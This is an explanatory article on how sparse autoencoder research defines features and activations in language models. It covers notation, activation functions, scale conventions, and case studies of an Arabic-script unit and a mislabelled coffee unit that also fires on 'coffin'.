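# How sparse autoencoder research defines features and activations

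## Activation vectors, sparse autoencoders and the notation used here

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers from one point in the larger model's computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a large set it has learned. Researchers hope the parts are easier to understand than the raw numbers. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks by taking their computation apart. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all trained SAEs on their own language models (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

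The parts are usually called "features", but the word has no settled meaning. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary and nodes of a circuit as things that interpretability researchers call features, then defines a feature as a subspace. "Activation" is also ambiguous, since it may mean a number inside the studied model or a number that the SAE computes from it. So "the feature's activation is high" can be a claim about several different objects, and nobody can check it without knowing which one is meant, so the equations distinguish them.

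### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, which the next layer uses to compute a new list. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second table of weights. A neuron is one of the hidden units in the middle of that calculation, and it outputs a single number for each token. The residual stream is the running list of numbers passed between blocks, to which every block adds its result.

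An activation vector $x$ is the list of $d$ numbers that a model holds at one chosen place for one token or input. The length $d$ depends on the place. The one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) has 128 numbers per token in its residual stream and 512 neurons in its MLP. A coordinate of $x$ is a neuron in the MLP but not in the residual stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studies the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so it has one $x$ per text. The two embedding models studied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) produce vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers.

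These numbers are easy to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once and can silence or stimulate any of them. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A high value on one of them shows only that one of the things it responds to is probably present.

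One possible reason a neuron responds to unrelated inputs is superposition, in which a model stores more components than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Bricken and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models without superposition, but abandoned the approach, and they explain its failure with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its inputs come in four equally common kinds, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise spreads its prediction over three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.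 Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A with B, even though nothing is in superposition.

The remaining option was to take the finished model as it is and look for better components inside it. The general method, dictionary learning, is older than language models and includes stronger algorithms than the SAE. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE because it can run on billions of activation vectors and because it can compute roughly as much as an MLP layer, which makes it less likely to find structure that the model itself could never use.

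Researchers now disagree about whether neurons are a poor unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has $m$ units, usually many more than the $d$ numbers in $x$. Papers also call a unit a latent, a feature or an SAE neuron. The SAE's width is $m$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, and Templeton and colleagues' widest SAE has 33,554,432 units.

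Encoding starts with a weighted sum. For each unit $i$ the SAE computes a pre-activation:

$$\pi_i(x) = e_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector, the $d$ weights that unit $i$ applies to $x$. The number $b_i$ is the unit's bias, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector shared by all units that roughly represents a typical $x$. The pre-activation is high when $x - b_{\text{dec}}$ points along $e_i$. Some papers don't subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$, which makes no substantive difference because adjusting $b_i$ can compensate for it.

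Next, an activation function $\sigma$ turns the $m$ pre-activations into $m$ unit activations, most of them zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x))$$

The unit activation $f_i(x)$ is the number that unit $i$ takes on $x$. Three activation functions dominate the literature. The oldest of them in this line of work is the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0, \pi_i(x))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero:

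$$f_i(x) = \pi_i(x) \text{ if } \pi_i(x) \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest, otherwise } 0$$

The rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), by Makhzani and Frey, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought it to language models at OpenAI. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each unit a positive threshold $\theta_i$. Below the threshold the unit activation is zero, and above it the pre-activation passes through whole:

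$$f_i(x) = \pi_i(x) \text{ if } \pi_i(x) > \theta_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The decoder then adds up the parts:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each unit contributes its decoder direction $d_i$, a vector with $d$ entries, multiplied by its unit activation $f_i(x)$. After training, $d_i$ stays fixed, while $f_i(x)$ varies with the input. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) says that $f_i(x)$ measures how much the SAE uses the unit and $d_i$ specifies what the unit represents. The dictionary is the set of decoder directions together with the rule that assigns the unit activations.

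In trained SAEs, $e_i$ and $d_i$ differ. In a replication published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does on an input. The reconstruction error adds up the squared differences between $x$ and its rebuilt version, coordinate by coordinate:

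$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

And L0 counts the units that are non-zero:

$$L_0(x) = \text{the number of units } i \text{ with } f_i(x) \neq 0$$

Researchers usually report the average of L0 over many inputs. This average was below 300 for each of the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had between one million and 34 million units. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, so the units may fail to capture as much as 35% of it. The effect of this error on the model can look small or large depending on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced activation vectors in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million units. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the vectors to zero, but the model's predictions became as poor as those of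 a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the encoder vectors, decoder directions and biases to make a loss small on average over a large set of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the code, weighted by $\lambda$.

ReLU SAEs use the L1 penalty, the sum of the unit activations, $S(f(x)) = \sum_i f_i(x)$. They don't penalize L0 directly because a small change in the weights almost never changes a count, which leaves gradient-based training no slope to follow. L1 has a slope, but it grows with the size of the unit activations as well as their number, so training pushes all of them below the values that would rebuild $x$ best, an effect called shrinkage.

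Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i(x)$ lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each term of the penalty by the length of $d_i$, and from then on they use "feature activation" for the product $f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$. This product equals $f_i(x)$ only when $d_i$ has length one.

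TopK needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes L0 in advance. JumpReLU SAEs do penalise L0, and the difficulty then lies in learning the thresholds. On a single input the loss is flat in $\theta_i$, apart from a sudden jump where the threshold crosses $\pi_i(x)$. Averaged over many inputs, the jumps blur into a slope, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate it from the inputs whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around the threshold. The slope vanishes when

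$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\middle|\; \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\right] = \lambda$$

The left side is roughly the average reduction in reconstruction error from using unit $i$ when its pre-activation is near the threshold. Training thus moves each threshold towards the point where that reduction equals the penalty $\lambda$. A unit that is zero on some input may have had a positive pre-activation there that was too small to justify the penalty.

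Values of $\lambda$ and unit activations cannot be compared across papers without a conversion. A unit activation of 2 could be very large in one paper and ordinary in another. Templeton and colleagues rescale their activation vectors so that the average squared length equals $d$, and they warn that their $\lambda$ of 5 is meaningful only at that scale. Gao and colleagues centre every vector and scale it to length one. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over coordinates but sum the penalty over units.

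### An example in two dimensions

Let $d = 2$ and $m = 3$, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, all of length one. The encoder vectors are the same three vectors, as in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero.

The activation vector $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ equals both $2 d_3$ and $1.2 d_1 + 1.6 d_2$, so both codes have zero reconstruction error. The code that uses unit 3 alone has an L0 of 1 and unit activations that sum to 2, while the other has an L0 of 2 and a sum of 2.8. Mixtures of the two also reconstruct $x$ exactly. For example, $0.6 d_1 + 0.8 d_2 + d_3$ has an L0 of 3 and a sum of 2.4. Both penalties are lowest for the code that uses $d_3$ alone, and only the penalty makes it the better code. We cannot tell from this arithmetic whether the studied model built $x$ from one component or from two.

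An SAE computes a code with one multiplication and an activation function rather than searching through possible codes. The pre-activations of $x$ without biases are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only unit 3, at 2, which reconstructs $x$ exactly. A ReLU without biases keeps all three units, and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice as long as $x$, because the overlapping directions count the same content twice. Adding biases of $(-1.6, -1.6, 0)$ changes the pre-activations to −0.4, 0 and 2, so only unit 3 stays active after the ReLU.

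The next input is $(1, 0)$, which is $d_1$. The pre-activations without biases are 1, 0 and 0.6. TopK keeps unit 1 at 1, which again reconstructs the input exactly. The biases that worked for the previous input change the pre-activations to −0.6, −1.6 and 0.6, so the ReLU leaves only unit 3 active, at 0.6. The reconstruction is (0.36, 0.48) and the squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. Someone who looked only at the unit activations would report a moderate amount of part 3 and none of part 1, although the input consists only of part 1.

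| Activation function | Code for (1.2, 1.6) | Squared error | Code for (1, 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases | (1.2, 1.6, 2) | 4 | (1, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| ReLU, biases (−1.6, −1.6, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.7, no biases | (1.2, 1.6, 2) | 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1, no biases | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the JumpReLU row, the threshold removes the stray 0.6 of unit 3 on $(1, 0)$ and leaves unit 1 at its full value of 1. A ReLU with biases of −0.7 would also remove the stray value, but it would cut unit 1 to 0.3. No threshold can make each input activate only one unit here, because unit 1 would have to be off at 1.2 and on at 1.

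TopK can do this because it compares units with one another. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this relative gating. They contrast it with the absolute gating of ReLU and JumpReLU, where each unit's value depends only on its own pre-activation. To tell whether unit 1 is active under TopK, one needs to know the other units' pre-activations as well as $x$ and $e_1$. This is one way the choice of architecture changes what an SAE learns.

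The ReLU's failure on $(1, 0)$ is also avoidable. Biases of $(0, 0, -2)$ switch unit 3 off for both inputs and let the SAE reconstruct both exactly, using two units for $x$. Summed over the two inputs, the biases $(-1.6, -1.6, 0)$ give a squared error of 0.64 and an L1 penalty of $2.6\lambda$, while the biases $(0, 0, -2)$ give zero error and a penalty of $3.8\lambda$. The SAE that gets $(1, 0)$ wrong therefore has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.53.

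Using separate encoder vectors avoids this problem. With $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$, $e_2 = (-1.33, 1)$ and $e_3 = (0, 1.25)$, a plain ReLU without biases gives unit 3 the value 2 on $x$ and unit 1 the value 1 on $(1, 0)$, with every other unit at zero up to rounding. The vector $e_1$ now points away from $d_3$, so content along $d_3$ no longer activates unit 1. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that units with similar decoder directions in their trained SAEs had encoder vectors that pointed further apart.

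A low error combined with a low L0 does not by itself show that an SAE has succeeded. If the SAE had a unit for every direction in the plane, TopK with $k = 1$ would rebuild every input perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how the inputs are organised. Gao and colleagues make the same point about SAEs of unlimited width.

### The same words and letters for different quantities

The example also shows that "activation" can refer to several different numbers. On $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the studied model's first coordinate is 1.2. The pre-activation of unit 1 also happens to be 1.2, but its unit activation under TopK is 0. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), on TopK SAEs for image models, distinguishes three stages: pre-activations $\pi$, "activations" $a$ after a ReLU, and a sparse code $z$ after TopK. In the example, $a$ is (1.2, 1.6, 2) and $z$ is (0, 0, 2), so the number of positive activations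 is three if counted in $a$ and one if counted in $z$.

Other papers are less careful with terms and symbols. Bricken and colleagues call $x$ the activation vector and $f_i(x)$ the activation of feature $i$, and in their appendix they call the units "autoencoder neurons". Shu and colleagues write $z$ for the model's vector and call the SAE's code the "activation vector". Gao and colleagues use $z$ for the code after TopK when they define their SAE, but use $z_i$ for the pre-activation when they test whether a unit predicts a known property.

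Four papers from 2026 use the same symbols for different things. Peng and colleagues write $x$ for the text, $f(x)$ for the model's representation of it, and $z_i$ for the feature's activation. Zhang and colleagues use $z$ for the pre-activations and $a$ for the unit activations, and call an SAE unit a "neuron". Zhang and Wang write $f_i(x)$ for the unit activation, where $x$ is a token position, not a vector. Joshi and colleagues write $a$ for the model's own activations and $h = \varphi(a)$ for any re-expression of them, such as an SAE's code.

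| Quantity | Equations above | Peng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and Wang | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or other model input | no symbol | $x$ | no symbol | $x$ | $x$ |
| Activation vector | $x$ | $f(x)$ | $x$ | $\varphi(x)$ | $a$ |
| Length of the activation vector | $d$ | $d$ | $n$ | $d_{\text{in}}$ | $d_a$ |
| Pre-activation | $\pi_i(x)$ | no symbol | $z_i$ | no symbol | no symbol |
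| Unit activation | $f_i(x)$ | $z_i(x)$, with a hat for a trained SAE | $a_i$ | $f_i(x)$ | a coordinate of $h$ |
| Decoder direction | $d_i$ | $a_i$, with a hat for a trained SAE | a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ | $d_i$ | no symbol |
| Width | $m$ | $m$ | $d$ | $m$ | $d_h$ |

The symbol $a_i$ is the most misleading one in the table. For example, the sentence "$a_1$ is zero on this input" has a different status in each of three notations when the input is the one with activation vector (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE is the TopK one with $k = 1$. It is true in the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where $a_1$ is the activation of unit 1 of the SAE, which is off. It is false in the notation of Joshi and colleagues, where $a_1$ is the first number in the model's own activation vector, 1.2. In the notation of Peng and colleagues it makes no sense, because $a_1$ is the direction (1, 0), which is the same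 on every input. Checking the sentence requires the trained SAE and its value of $k$ in Zhang and colleagues' notation, but only the studied model in Joshi and colleagues' notation.

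## A feature as one unit of a trained autoencoder

The most concrete definition of a feature is a single unit of the SAE's encoder output. Templeton and colleagues (2024) write, "We refer to the units of this high-dimensional layer as 'features.'" By this definition, an SAE of width 4,096 has 4,096 features, and anyone who has its weights can list them all. A unit counts as a feature even if it means nothing or never fires. In the widest SAE in the 2024 paper, about 65% of the features were zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

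A year earlier, Bricken and colleagues used "feature" more loosely. They applied it to a hypothetical "basic set" of meaningful directions, to something that has a direction and an activation, and, in their appendix, to the outputs of the SAE's hidden layer. Because of this confusion, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used a different term in *Gemma Scope*, a Google DeepMind release of more than 400 SAEs. They call what the SAE has learned "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself may contain.

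### The parts of a unit

A unit consists of an encoder vector $e_i$ with its bias, a function $f_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. Calling a unit active on an input describes $f_i$, but calling two units similar could refer to their encoder vectors and biases, their functions or their decoder directions.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 SAEs trained on Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B, separates an "encoder view" of a unit from a "decoder view". The encoder view concerns which inputs activate the unit and how strongly, and the decoder view concerns the geometry of the decoder directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) similarly describes features as "representations" when one looks back towards the input and as "actions" when one looks forward to the output.

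The number of features can depend on whether we count them by encoder vector or decoder direction. Neel Nanda, replicating the work of Bricken and colleagues, also found that more than half of the units fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare units had nearly the same encoder vector, and on one input 95% of them fired together, yet their decoder directions differed. They are therefore one feature repeated many times if counted by encoder vector, but many different features if counted by decoder direction.

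A unit's decoder direction can also suggest that the unit stands for a whole component when it fires in only some of the cases where that component is present. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this failure, called absorption, which occurs when one component of the model implies another. The unit's decoder direction matches the implied component exactly, but its encoder switches the unit off whenever the other component is present.

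It matters which part of a unit researchers use. A dashboard is a web page that shows the texts that activate one unit most strongly, a histogram of the unit's activations, and the unit's effect on the model's output. Dashboards usually show this effect as logit weights, which estimate how much the decoder direction raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token.

| Practice | What it takes from the unit |
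|---|---|
| Top texts and histogram on a dashboard | $f_i$ |
| Logit weights on a dashboard | $d_i$ |
| Ablation, which replaces $x$ by $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$ | $f_i$ and $d_i$ |
| Automatic label | $f_i$ on sample texts, sometimes also logit weights |
| Steering | $d_i$, multiplied by a number the researcher picks |

None of these displays $e_i$, which enters only through $f_i$.

Most people learn about a unit through its label. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude 2 write a label for each unit from up to 49 excerpts. Some came from the top of the unit's activation range, some from lower intervals and some from random text. Claude also received the output tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, so both $f_i$ and $d_i$ influenced the label. It then used the label to predict the unit's activations on up to 60 other excerpts. Other pipelines leave out the logit weights,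 so their labels are guesses about $f_i$ alone.

### The Arabic-script unit of 2023

Bricken and colleagues' most detailed case is A/1/3450, which is unit 3450 in dictionary 1 for transformer A. It fires on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. The model has one layer and was weak even by 2023 standards, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. But few later studies have tied a unit to a concept so explicitly, because here a formula could stand in for the concept.

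The formula, or proxy, compares how probable a string $s$ is in Arabic script with how probable it is in the training data as a whole. The researchers compute the first probability with Bayes' rule, and the overall probability of the string then cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) - \log P(\text{Arabic})$$

*Towards Monosemanticity* sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character of the string $s$ belongs to a Unicode block for Arabic script, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. For tokens that hold only part of a character, it uses the fraction of sampled occurrences that belong to Arabic script. A string's score is $\ln(P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic}))$, and a token's score is the highest score among strings that end with it. If $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.0013, roughly the share of Arabic tokens in the data, a purely Arabic string scores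 about 6.6 and a string with one non-Arabic character scores about −16.4.

For whole characters, the likelihood ratio amounts to a yes-or-no test of whether the character is Arabic. This test slightly understates how well the unit detects Arabic text, because it counts a full stop inside an Arabic sentence as not Arabic.

The researchers used this proxy to measure specificity, meaning how often the concept is present when the unit fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active, a share more than 600 times as large. The share among active tokens rises from 25% when the unit is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. "The unit fires on Arabic script" therefore describes the unit's high activations well but its lowest ones poorly.

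The unit did less well on sensitivity, which is how often it fires when the concept is present. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and unit A/1/3134 fired on those five instead. When a letter takes two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. At least four units in this dictionary respond to Arabic or related scripts. The summary figure is a correlation of 0.74 between the unit's activation and the thresholded proxy over 40 million tokens. Missed tokens and false alarms both lower this correlation, so it doesn't measure how many Arabic tokens the unit misses.

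The remaining tests concern the decoder direction. The tokens with the highest logit weights were mostly Arabic characters or pieces of them. Ablating the unit in a short Arabic passage made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the unit at its highest observed value, the continuations were consistent with the unit representing Arabic script. Since the SAE's training never used the model's output, these results are independent evidence that the unit matters to the model's computation.

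Bricken and colleagues also checked that the SAE had not just copied a neuron. They searched each neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script and found only one example across all the neurons. The unit's decoder direction has 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, each for a different neuron, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose output correlates best with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a unit whose activations have a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

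The method depends on having a good proxy. The proxy for another unit, which fires on DNA sequences, missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, so it was less sensitive than the unit. A disagreement between the two can therefore come from an error in the proxy. A concept such as brain science cannot be identified by a list of characters, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 firings of each of four chosen units against a written description. It rated the strong firings as highly consistent with the description and the weak ones as less so. They report more difficulty measuring sensitivity, so for abstract concepts only the other half of the 2023 comparison, checking whether the concept is present when the unit fires, works well.

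### A coffee unit that fires on coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tests units from 32 of the Llama Scope SAEs, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE has 32,768 units with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The paper identifies each unit by its layer and number.

Unit 18/9463, "mentions of coffee and related terms", mostly fits its label. It activates on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though not on "portafilter" or "ristretto". Its average and maximum activations rise across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to clearly about coffee. The model normally completes "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but steering with the unit changes this to coffee.

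Unit 29/30028 is labelled "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers steered against it with a coefficient of −20 on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Unit 18/6893, labelled as being about Morocco, also responds to "morsel" and "morals", and steering with it produces the word "morning".

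Ronge and colleagues conclude that such units undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. They are right about that claim, but the unit definition still holds. In 29/30028 the two views agree, since $f_i$ responds to "coff" and subtracting $d_i$ suppresses a word that starts with it. The error is in the label. If "coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in the sampled texts, nearly every text on which the unit fires will be about coffee, and a labelling model will label the unit "coffee". A 2023-style specificity test might also miss the error, because the share of firings on coffee would still be high. Finding it requires inputs that contain the token "coff" but not the word "coffee".

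Other examples show how little can be inferred about a unit from its label. Three units in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the label "references to coffee" but fire on different parts of the same text and have different effects when used for steering. Layer 18 alone has five units about coffee or cafés. The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each of the five labels and measured all five units on all the terms. If the labels distinguished the units, each unit should have scored highest on its own list, but only two did. One of the other three, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone but does fire after "cup of", including in "cup of poison". A separate unit, labelled as being about climate change, is active on more than 96% of all tokens.

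Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. So we know wrong labels are easy to find in one public collection, but not how common they are.

### Why "activation 20" needs a convention

Even with the unit and its label settled, the size of a unit activation is partly arbitrary. For any positive number $c$,

$$\big(c\,f_i(x)\big)\,\frac{d_i}{c} = f_i(x)\,d_i$$

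In a ReLU SAE, this rescaling multiplies $e_i$ and $b_i$ by $c$ and divides $d_i$ by $c$. It changes neither the reconstructions nor the set of inputs on which the unit fires. A unit's activation on an input can therefore be 20 in one SAE and 2 in an otherwise equivalent one. Setting a convention for the length of $d_i$ removes the ambiguity.

Under the 2023 convention of length-one decoder directions, $f_i(x)$ is the length of what the unit adds to the reconstruction. The 2024 product $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ is that same length for a $d_i$ of any size, so $c$ leaves it unchanged. Anthropic gives the conversion from the second convention to the first:

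$$e_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert_2\, e_i, \qquad b_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert_2\, b_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2}$$

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) repeats these formulas for a JumpReLU SAE but omits multiplying the threshold $\theta_i$ by the same length. Without that step, the conversion changes which inputs make the unit fire.

A second scale comes from the activation vectors. If a researcher doubles every $x$ before training and the SAE adapts, all unit activations double as well. The published SAEs differ in this too:

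| SAEs | Length of $d_i$ | Scale of the activation vectors | Value reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 1 | none stated | $f_i(x)$ |
| Templeton and colleagues | free | average squared length $d$ | $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 1 | average squared length 1 in training, original scale afterwards | $f_i(x)$ |
| He and colleagues | free in training, 1 afterwards | average length $\sqrt{d}$ in training, original scale afterwards | $f_i(x)$ |

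The 2024 paper therefore has no equivalent of the value of 5, above which the Arabic-script unit was 98% specific. Values are also not freely comparable between layers of one model. Ronge and colleagues observe that units labelled with coffee take larger values in deeper layers. After training, He and colleagues return their SAEs to the original scale, so a unit's activation depends on the length of the activation vectors at that layer. Lieberum and colleagues warn that these lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The deeper coffee units may have larger values simply because the vectors there are longer.

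In a TopK autoencoder, rescaling one unit can change its rank and therefore which units are kept. He et al. avoid this by applying a ReLU to each unit's pre-activation, multiplying the result by the length of $d_i$, and ranking units by this product, which rescaling does not change.

Steering coefficients have the same problem. In their main text, Ronge and colleagues describe multiplying the unit's output by the coefficient $\gamma$ and adding the result to the original output. This replaces $f_i(x)$ with $(1 + \gamma) f_i(x)$, so a unit at zero stays at zero. But in their list of settings, they describe multiplying the feature vector by the coefficient, which would add $\gamma\, d_i$ whether or not the unit fires. With $\gamma = -20$, the change to $x$ is $-20 f_i(x)\, d_i$ under the first description and $-20\, d_i$ under the second. Anyone repeating the coffin experiment needs to know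 which was used. Templeton and colleagues state their steering strengths as multiples of a unit's highest observed value, which removes the dependence on $c$, though the highest value still depends on the texts sampled.

### Two equally good codes for one vector

Rescaling leaves the same units active. A more serious ambiguity concerns which units are active at all. Take again the three decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $x = (1, 1)$. Then

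$$x = d_1 + d_2 = 0.25\, d_1 + 1.25\, d_3$$

Both codes have zero error and an L0 of 2, so neither measure distinguishes them. One uses units 1 and 2 equally, and the other is mostly unit 3, so explaining $x$ by the labels of the active units gives a different explanation for each code.

This would be harmless if labels were perfect, since an ideal label for unit 3 would amount to a blend of the labels for units 1 and 2. With imperfect labels the gap can become as large as one likes. Suppose a dictionary contains $d_1$, $d_2$ and a direction proportional to $d_2 - \alpha d_1$ for some positive $\alpha$. Then

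$$d_1 + d_2 = (1 + \alpha)\, d_1 + (d_2 - \alpha d_1)$$

The left side uses unit 1 with a weight of 1, and the right side uses it with a weight of $1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 9$, any error in the label of unit 1 has ten times as much weight in the second explanation as in the first.

Several criteria could break the tie. The L1 penalty is lower for $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$ than for $(1, 1, 0)$, because its entries sum to 1.5 instead of 2. But L1 is mainly a trainable substitute for L0, so a lower L1 penalty is a weak reason to think one explanation truer than another. A penalty on the largest entry would favor $(1, 1, 0)$. Another proposal is to choose the code with the shortest description, where values a unit often takes get shorter descriptions than unusual ones. This has a clearer rationale, but it makes the explanation of one input depend on the statistics of all the others.

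A trained SAE assigns exactly one code to each $x$, so we can check whether unit 3 is active on a given input. The answer depends on the encoder as well as the decoder directions, because a new encoder trained for the same decoder could produce a different code without increasing error or L0. Defining a feature as a unit makes this easy to miss, since it treats the activation $f_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$ as parts of one thing even though $d_i$ does not determine $f_i$.

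### The geometry that each architecture assumes

The encoder's choice is also limited by its activation function. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, a study led from Harvard, describe this limit as a projection. An SAE computes its pre-activations $\pi(x)$ and then moves to the nearest point in a set $S$ of permitted codes:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_{z \in S} \lVert z - \pi(x) \rVert_2^2$$

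For ReLU, $S$ contains all codes without negative entries, and TopK adds the requirement that at most $k$ entries are non-zero. With pre-activations $(1.2, 1.6, 2)$ and $k = 1$, keeping only unit 3 gives a squared distance of $1.2^2 + 1.6^2 = 4$, while keeping only unit 2 gives 5.44 and keeping only unit 1 gives 6.56. The nearest code in $S$ is therefore $(0, 0, 2)$, which is what TopK returns. JumpReLU combines two such projections, one for the amount above the threshold and one for the on-off decision.

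The choice of $S$ determines the shape of a unit's receptive field, the region of activation vectors on which it fires. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a unit to fire only on one concept, that boundary must separate the concept's vectors from those of all other concepts. No flat boundary can do this for a concept whose vectors are surrounded on every side by those of other concepts.

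Under TopK, a unit fires when its pre-activation is among the $k$ highest. Without biases, multiplying $x - b_{\text{dec}}$ by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the region where a unit fires consists of wedges that open out from $b_{\text{dec}}$. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle. Its fixed $k$ also suits concepts that all need the same number of units.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, treating each cluster as a concept. They scored units by F1, which equals 1 when a unit fires on every vector of a concept and on nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that a straight line could not separate. TopK SAEs had moderate scores on both.

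A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. The TopK SAE used the same number of units for every cluster. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension; the 6-dimensional cluster needed $k = 8$. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more units for higher-dimensional clusters and explained 80% of the variance in nearly all the clusters.

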